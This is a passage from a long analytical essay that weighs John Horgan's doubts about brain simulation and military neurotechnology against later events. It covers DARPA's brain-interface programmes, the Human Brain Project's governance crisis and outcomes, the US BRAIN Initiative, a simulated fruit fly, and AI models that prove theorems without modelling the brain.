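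Finally, Horgan thought the Pentagon had become "much cagier" about its motives. He contrasted this with an interview from about ten years earlier with Alan Rudolph, who managed DARPA's research on brain-machine interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a machine. Rudolph had talked openly about "performance enhancement" with electrodes inside or outside the skull, and imagined soldiers controlling a jet by thought, as Clint Eastwood does in the 1982 film *Firefox*. He said DARPA would not put implants in healthy people "any time soon", but added that twenty years earlier nobody would have expected doctors to aim lasers into eyes, and that his agency "leaves the door open on what's possible". By 2013 the White House was emphasizing treatment for soldiers with post-traumatic stress, brain injury and memory loss.

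One candid manager and one press release are weak evidence that policy had changed. The White House also mentioned "a new generation of information processing systems" among DARPA's interests. Two weeks before Horgan's post, the US military magazine Diálogo Américas (2013) had announced the $50 million under the headline *Better Understanding of Human Brain Supports National Security*. Still, Horgan was right that DARPA had not lost interest in healthy soldiers, since it announced a programme specifically for them in March 2018.

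### Arms races and gullible generals

Horgan had already raised his main ethical objections in 2010. He asked whether neuroweapons would make the world safer or just start a new arms race, and whether researchers had considered how people in other countries would see the American programme. He also asked whether neuroscientists who called bionic warriors a fantasy should "exploit the U.S. military's gullibility".

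Horgan developed the arms-race argument in his 2017 talk, using drones as the precedent. The United States had led the way, and scores of countries and groups now had their own. "No society has ever maintained a monopoly on novel weapons," he said, so any American advantage would be temporary and the world would end up more dangerous. Drones are a fair example of how weapons spread, but they don't show that American restraint would have stopped other countries from developing them. A defender of DARPA would dispute that it would have. Horgan's question about foreign opinion is important here, since a rival may start its own programme merely because it believes the Americans expect neuroweapons to work.

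The complaint about gullibility assumes the opposite, that the weapons won't work. The harm then is that scientists are misleading their funders, much as Horgan thought Markram had misled the European Union. Researchers could reply that DARPA exists to fund long shots and that its money supports useful neuroscience even when the application fails. That defence is reasonable if they were honest about the odds when they applied.

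Horgan did not object to all military money. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, he admitted that in 2005 he had accepted a fee from a defence contractor for ideas on fighting terrorism. The only idea he expected to work was distributing the writings of Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, and it was the only one the contractor rejected. Sharp had begun that work in 1968 with a DARPA grant, which Horgan called his favourite example of well-spent Pentagon money. Horgan also accepted that defence research had improved civilian health care and transport.

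By 2018 he was unsure how close the technology was. In *Are Cyborg Warriors a Good Idea?*, for Scientific American, he wrote that he suspected and hoped that "second-rate researchers have conned second-rate Pentagon program managers" into expecting science fiction to become real soon. But he worried that a breakthrough might be near, because people had thought cochlear implants, which restore hearing through electrodes in the auditory nerve, were impossible "until they weren't".

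Horgan could consistently think a weapon unlikely and still want a moratorium on it, if it would do enough harm. But his argument that nobody can read or control a mind without cracking the neural code implies that bionic soldiers are about as remote as simulated brains. They might be less remote, because some military devices may not need a general theory of how the brain encodes information. Engineers made cochlear implants work without one.

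### From a chocolate bar to a fighter jet

DARPA's work on paralysis provides the best evidence for Horgan's fear. In 2012 Jan Scheuermann, who had a neurodegenerative disorder, used a brain implant to steer a robotic arm and feed herself chocolate, but she managed only a nibble before the arm jerked the bar away. The researchers later removed the implant because her scalp was receding around its port and a brain infection could have killed her. Horgan took his account of her from Raffi Khatchadourian's article in The New Yorker.

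Before they did so, another DARPA contractor, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, had Scheuermann control an F-35 flight simulator with her thoughts. DARPA was thrilled and ordered more research of this kind. Andrew Schwartz, who led the work on her implant, saw the flight experiments as stunts with little medical justification, and he and the agency stopped working together. Within about a decade, researchers had tried Rudolph's *Firefox* idea in a simulator, using a device meant for a paralysed patient. They had not tried it with a healthy soldier, since no sensible doctor would have given one that implant.

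Three of DARPA's other programmes had openly medical aims, as Live Science reported in 2014:

- Restoring Active Memory, to develop memory prostheses
- SUBNETS, to ease conditions such as post-traumatic stress and depression by measuring and stimulating neurons
- HAPTIX, to give amputees prosthetic hands they could both control and feel

In 2018 Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and his colleagues reported results from the memory programme. They tested epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, stimulating the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, with patterns calculated from each patient's own brain activity. Scores on memory tests rose by 35 to 37% over baseline. This was a short experiment in a small group, far from a prosthesis that a brain-injured veteran could use at home. The method did not require a complete theory of memory,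 only the patterns that accompanied successful recall in each patient.

In *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), DARPA listed its achievements as thought-controlled limbs, a restored sense of touch, better memory and relief from otherwise untreatable depression, but gave no figures. Horgan had called the results of implants for depression disappointing.

### Headsets for healthy soldiers

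*Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) described DARPA's aim for the 2018 programme, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), as a portable device for "able-bodied Service members" that could read from the brain and write to it. DARPA planned to end the four-year effort with a demonstration on a defence task, such as controlling drones or defending computer networks. Al Emondi, the programme's manager, argued that future conflicts might move too fast for people to manage unaided, and that such devices could keep commanders "meaningfully involved".

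The main obstacle was that skin, skull and brain tissue scatter and weaken signals. DARPA chose six teams in 2019. Some tried to read brain activity from outside the head with light, ultrasound or magnetic fields. Others planned to put tiny particles into the brain without surgery, to convert neurons' signals into a form a headset could detect. In *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, DARPA set the target at 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of tissue, with reading and writing in 50 milliseconds. At the density of Markram's model of rat cortex, that much tissue would hold about 1.7 million neurons. Several devices could work together, but even a successful headset would be far from reading a soldier's thoughts neuron by neuron.

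The research organization Battelle (2019), which led one team, invited readers to imagine a soldier putting on a helmet and directing several unmanned vehicles by thought. In December 2020, Battelle said its particles had achieved "precise reading and writing to neurons" in the first phase and that it was moving to the second. It might run human trials if selected for a third. DARPA now lists N3 as complete, but its description of the programme gives targets but no results. This is weak evidence for thought-controlled drone swarms, so Horgan's doubts seem better founded here than his fears.

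Implants have advanced further. The neurosec newsletter's *Neurotechnology in 2025* describes BISC, a DARPA-funded chip unveiled in December 2025. It is 50 micrometres thick, lies on the surface of the brain and has 65,536 electrodes, of which it can use 1,024 at once. A device like this could make implants much better for patients, but it still requires surgery, which is why DARPA wanted a headset for everyone else.

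### Moreno's case for living with military neuroscience

Horgan often relied on Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, who drew milder conclusions from the same evidence. In *Mind Wars*, Moreno (2006) surveyed military interest in brain-machine interfaces, anti-sleep drugs, mind-reading technology and drugs to dull soldiers' emotional reactions to violence. He wanted scientists and citizens to confront the ethics of such work, but thought the country might be able to meet the needs of both security and civil liberty.

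Horgan acknowledged that Moreno is not a pacifist and does not think neuroweapons are inherently worse than other weapons. A gas that knocks people out may be more humane than a bomb, and a brain scan more humane than torture. Some neuroscientists took a stricter position and asked colleagues to pledge not to help apply their field to violations of human rights or international law. The pledge would rule out certain uses of neuroscience but still let scientists accept Pentagon grants.

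Moreno also saw that the same discovery can have both medical and military uses. In *Military Mind Wars*, he wrote that any neuroscience technology one can think of has a military or counterintelligence application. If so, refusing DARPA's money would not keep brain research out of weapons, since the Pentagon can use research that NIH funds. But the funder still influences what researchers try next, as Schwartz found when DARPA asked for more flight simulators.

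The medical benefits are a stronger defence of DARPA than its intentions are. DARPA said the risks of surgery had limited its implants to volunteers with a clinical need, so patients stood to gain first. A successful N3 headset might also have spared some patients an operation.

DARPA also consulted independent legal and ethical experts while designing N3, and required applicants to explain how they would deal with ethical problems. Obama asked his bioethics commission to examine the whole BRAIN Initiative. Horgan had said in 2013 that the public should not leave the question to officials, their appointees and neuroscientists. The N3 experts were advisers, and DARPA did not say they could stop anything.

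DARPA also promised that published results would help people outside the agency consider the technology. Open publication makes secret abuses less likely and gives doctors results they can use. It also lets other countries copy the work, which is how Horgan expected an arms race to start.

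## Did events prove Horgan right?

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 and ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, so Horgan's central forecast was right. It is harder to tell whether he was right about the cause, because Markram and his colleagues ran the project badly and it began to turn away from whole-brain simulation after only 18 months.

### The revolt of 2014

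In spring 2014, Markram and the two other scientists on the HBP's executive committee were planning the project's second phase. They decided to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide, from the core programme. Horgan had complained that Markram's simulated brains could not think, and this decision removed research on thinking from the project's core. Eighteen laboratories lost their places. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that the committee also eliminated research on monkeys and other non-human primates. Most of the remaining experiments would produce human brain images and atlases, without testing what the mapped parts do.

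The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent had joined the HBP despite their doubts. They now believed that its organizers had recruited well-funded laboratories for their credibility and data, and were pushing them out.

On 7 July 2014, Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. About 130 scientists signed at first, according to PBS's *Scientists Say European Human Brain Project is Doomed to Failure*, and the number eventually passed 800. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn, and Kevan Martin and Rodney Douglas, who had questioned Markram in Bern two years earlier. They called the HBP's approach "overly narrow" and asked the Commission to review its science and management. Mainen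 said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project lacked "a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

If the Commission refused, the signatories wanted it to spend the money on ordinary grants to individual researchers, and they would boycott the HBP's "partnering projects". The threat was serious because the HBP relied on those partners for about half of its budget and, as Frégnac and Laurent pointed out, for data to fill its databases.

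### What the mediators found

The HBP's board of directors agreed to mediation in September 2014, and a committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project examined the dispute. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board voted to disband the executive committee on 26 February 2015, before the mediators had published anything. Their 53-page report followed in March. Theil wrote in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* that all but two of the mediators agreed with the critics almost point by point. One mediator, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter before joining the committee, so not all of them were neutral.

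They found that Markram chaired every body that made decisions or managed the project, and sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. He and two colleagues controlled how the consortium distributed its money, some of which went to their own projects. Dayan said he could not remember a project of this size that was so atrociously run. Theil put more of the blame on the European Commission, which had chosen the HBP through a secret jury of 25 experts, few of them neuroscientists, and then failed to insist on the usual checks.

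The mediators also criticized the science, calling the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, 2015). They thought it had exaggerated the likely medical benefits. They fully supported the work on shared data and software, but recommended setting fewer and more achievable goals, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and testing models on concrete problems such as how animals find their way. According to Scientific American's *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015), most of the HBP's directors resisted because they feared these changes would turn a "visionary project into an average one".

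The Commission's own reviewers said less about simulation, but they too wanted fairer decision-making. The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* quoted their advice to avoid "at all costs creating unrealistic expectations".

Markram lost his place in the project's leadership. By autumn 2015 he had stopped attending its internal meetings, and his managers had ordered him not to talk to the press. Eight years later he still thought the trouble was that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

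Markram's successors restored the cognitive research and opened more of the budget to competition. In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms, which it later combined into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, atlases and simulation tools. By then, HBP leaders had begun to say that simulation had always been just a way to organize the world's neuroscience data. The Commission's cautiously worded 2013 press release partly supports this claim, but Markram's TED talk does not.

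### What €607 million bought

The HBP cost less than the headlines of 2013 suggested. Miryam Naddaf reported in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that the project received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation for the Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), attributes the whole €607 million to the EU. By either figure, the EU spent much less than Horgan had expected.

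The money supported more than 500 researchers, who published over 3,000 papers. Their best-known product is a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 structures in the human brain, which combines data from many post-mortem brains to allow for differences between people. While making it, the researchers identified six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex. Another team mapped CA1, a part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A whole human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons.

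The HBP did simulate entire human brains, but much more coarsely. The Virtual Brain, a program that HBP researchers developed further, treats each brain region as a unit and uses scans of a person's nerve fibres to set how strongly the regions affect one another. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues use such models to work out where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, so that surgeons know what to remove. Their clinical trial, EPINOV, began in 2019 and recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for its results in July 2024.

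If the method works, it will help patients even if no one has cracked the neural code, because the model only has to reproduce how abnormal activity spreads. But the model contains no individual neurons, and it is not the simulated brain Markram promised.

Katrin Amunts, the HBP's scientific director from 2016, said in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* that the project had achieved its aim of "a change in the way neuroscience is done". Pipa and colleagues largely agree, and credit the HBP with a "transformative impact" on several fields. Their praise is somewhat less convincing because the Commission was assessing its own investment and the HBP had set the 15 performance targets, of which it exceeded nine. They also concede that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is "still in its early phase".

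Better evidence comes from people who had no obligation to praise the project. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the HBP ended. The Commission rejected a first application but later granted €38 million to develop it until 2026. John Ngai, who directs the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, considers EBRAINS a valuable tool. Frégnac was more critical, telling Naddaf, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist at the University of Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and saw none.

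### Right for the right reasons?

The critics' scientific objections were close to Horgan's. Tim Requarth, whose New York Times article Horgan had worked from in 2013, set them out in 2015 in Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures*. Like Horgan, he wrote that scientists mostly did not understand the code that neurons use, and had no theory for deciding whether to simulate molecules, cells or something larger. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can ignore individual atoms because they know from physics that pressure and temperature are enough.

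Edvard Moser told Requarth that anyone simulating a brain "has to start with some hypothesis about how it works". Eve Marder of Brandeis University, an adviser to the BRAIN Initiative, expected modellers to fill the gaps in their data with guesses and end up with a model "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". Horgan had made the argument about missing theory in 2010, four years before the open letter.

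Horgan did not predict the failure of governance. He came closest in 2013, but his complaint then was about Markram's credibility rather than how the project was run. Better management might well have prevented the revolt. The graphene project, which won its funding on the same day, shared power among its members and caused little controversy, although it also had an easier task. But no committee structure could have supplied the connectome or the hypotheses that the Human Brain Project lacked.

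Markram's Blue Brain Project, which had its own Swiss funding, is a cleaner test of bottom-up simulation than the HBP because nobody made it change course. It ran for almost twenty years, until December 2024, and never produced the simulation of a complete rat brain that Markram had expected by 2010. A non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software.

Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, called the promise of a digital brain a "neuromyth", a story that helped Blue Brain and the HBP win more than €1 billion in funding. He traced how their public goal shifted from building a brain to building databases. He also argued that the 2015 rat-cortex model's resemblance to living brains does not show that all its biological detail was necessary or correct, because much simpler models also produce sparse firing and travelling waves. Matching individual spikes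 would not show this either, because different combinations of excitation and inhibition can make a neuron fire in exactly the same way.

Frégnac discussed a possible solution from Christof Koch and Michael Buice, a version of the Turing test in which a trained observer tries to distinguish recordings of real tissue from recordings of simulated tissue. Modellers would add a biological mechanism only if the observer could detect the difference it made. This is a good answer to Horgan because it gives modellers a way to decide what to include without first knowing the neural code. Its weakness is that the result depends on what the observer measures. For example, someone who records only spikes cannot distinguish a neuron silenced by inhibition from a neuron at rest.

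### The American record

Horgan also expected the BRAIN Initiative to disappoint, but that forecast has proved less accurate. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (August 2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault checked which predictions in *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 essay collection, had come true. He found that the Allen Institute had delivered the atlases it promised. Anyone can now download its data on how neurons differ in their genes, shape and electrical behaviour, how they connect, and how they respond to what an animal senses.

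The federal programme has comparable successes. In the Society for Neuroscience's *BRAIN Initiative Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary*, Ngai praised the "staggering depth and breadth" of the programme's census of brain cell types. In May 2024, according to the BRAIN Initiative, NIH-funded researchers produced the most detailed three-dimensional reconstruction yet of human brain tissue. The sample was about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain.

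Nobody can yet record every spike from every neuron in a mammal's brain, as the Brain Activity Map aimed to do. Mineault thinks such goals were useful even when the method first proposed did not work, because engineers learned from them which abilities were worth having. One recent technique traces densely packed neurons by labelling them with DNA barcodes and expanding the tissue. Mineault is less positive about medicine, where turning discoveries into treatments "continues to be hard". Horgan's scepticism about quick cures has held up better than his scepticism about the tools.

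According to Weiler's *The BRAIN Initiative*, the programme spent roughly $4 billion in its first decade, more than the $3 billion Horgan had expected it to spend over its whole life. Congress then cut its budget by 40% in a single year. The cut is poor evidence that the science failed, because part of the budget was a temporary supplement that was always going to run out.

Mineault blames the HBP's weaker results partly on Markram's overpromising, but mostly on its reliance on computation. No instruments existed to measure many of the details the HBP wanted to simulate, and it never planned to build them. He quotes the reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration, who found the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

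### A fly brain in a simulated body

Progress in mapping brains has made a new kind of simulation possible. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent years correcting its mistakes. Other researchers used the wiring and highly simplified neurons to build a model that could predict activity in some of the pathways from the senses to movement.

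In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Meneses explains in *The Brain in Higher Resolution* that signals from the virtual surroundings enter the brain model, the resulting activity steers the body, and the body's movements change what the fly senses next. In the company's demonstration, the simulated fly heads for food, stops to groom itself when virtual dust builds up, then goes on to feed.

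Eon took the wiring diagram, the neuron model and the body from earlier work. The researchers who made a realistic fly body had trained it to move by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), without using the connectome. Eon compares its approach to driving a car with the wheel and pedals rather than simulating the engine. Its fly has only a few senses and behaviours and cannot learn, and the model leaves out hormones and internal states such as hunger. The computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross nevertheless greeted it as a step towards the Singularity. A commentator whom Meneses cites thinks talk of the first "brain upload" merges several separate studies into one exaggerated story.

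Even so, the simulated fly is some evidence against Horgan's view. It senses and acts, which Blue Brain's column could not do, and nobody had to decipher a fly's neural code first. For some pathways, the wiring and crude model neurons were enough. But the engineers had to set some of the links between brain activity and movement by hand, which meant deciding what the firing of particular neurons should make the body do, and that is a small part of the neural code.

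Simulations of mammalian brains are larger but further from reproducing behaviour. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced that they had used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons, and nobody has mapped its connectome.

### Machines that reason without the neural code

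Horgan also dismissed forecasts that machines would soon outthink people, because scientists did not understand the neural code. This part of his case has held up worst. By 2026, AI models built without simulating a brain were solving research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades.

These models consist of artificial neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on another number. Most have no spikes, and none has ion channels or dendrites. Developers train a model to predict text by making vast numbers of small changes to its weights, then reward it for solving problems correctly. The original idea came from brain research, but in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), the neuroscientist David Sussillo describes how the two fields have since diverged.

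Neuroscientists have not settled whether and how brains "compute." Two of them and a philosopher debate the question in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (December 2026). Horgan was right that the brain's code would be hard to crack, but he wrongly assumed that a machine must work like a brain to match one. His cargo-cult comparison does not fit AI developers, who were not trying to copy the brain.

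AI developers do not fully understand how their own models encode information. Training finds weights that work, and researchers try to interpret them afterwards. This is possible because developers can measure success by checking whether a proof is valid, without a theory of how the model reasons. Blue Brain's researchers had no comparable test.

Machine proofs count against Horgan's argument even though proving theorems is only one part of human thought, because mathematics is a significant part and he cited scientists' ignorance of the neural code as a reason to doubt machine intelligence in general. They don't weaken his case against uploading, since a machine that finds proofs in its own way doesn't show how to copy a person's memories.

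In 2021 Frégnac compared the likely disappointment over the HBP with the slump in AI research that followed the field's failed promises in the 1970s. AI recovered, and Mineault credits its recent advances with improving the atlases, tools and models that neuroscientists use. The software that traced the fly's neurons is one example. AI may yet help researchers find the neural code, although it was developed without knowledge of that code.
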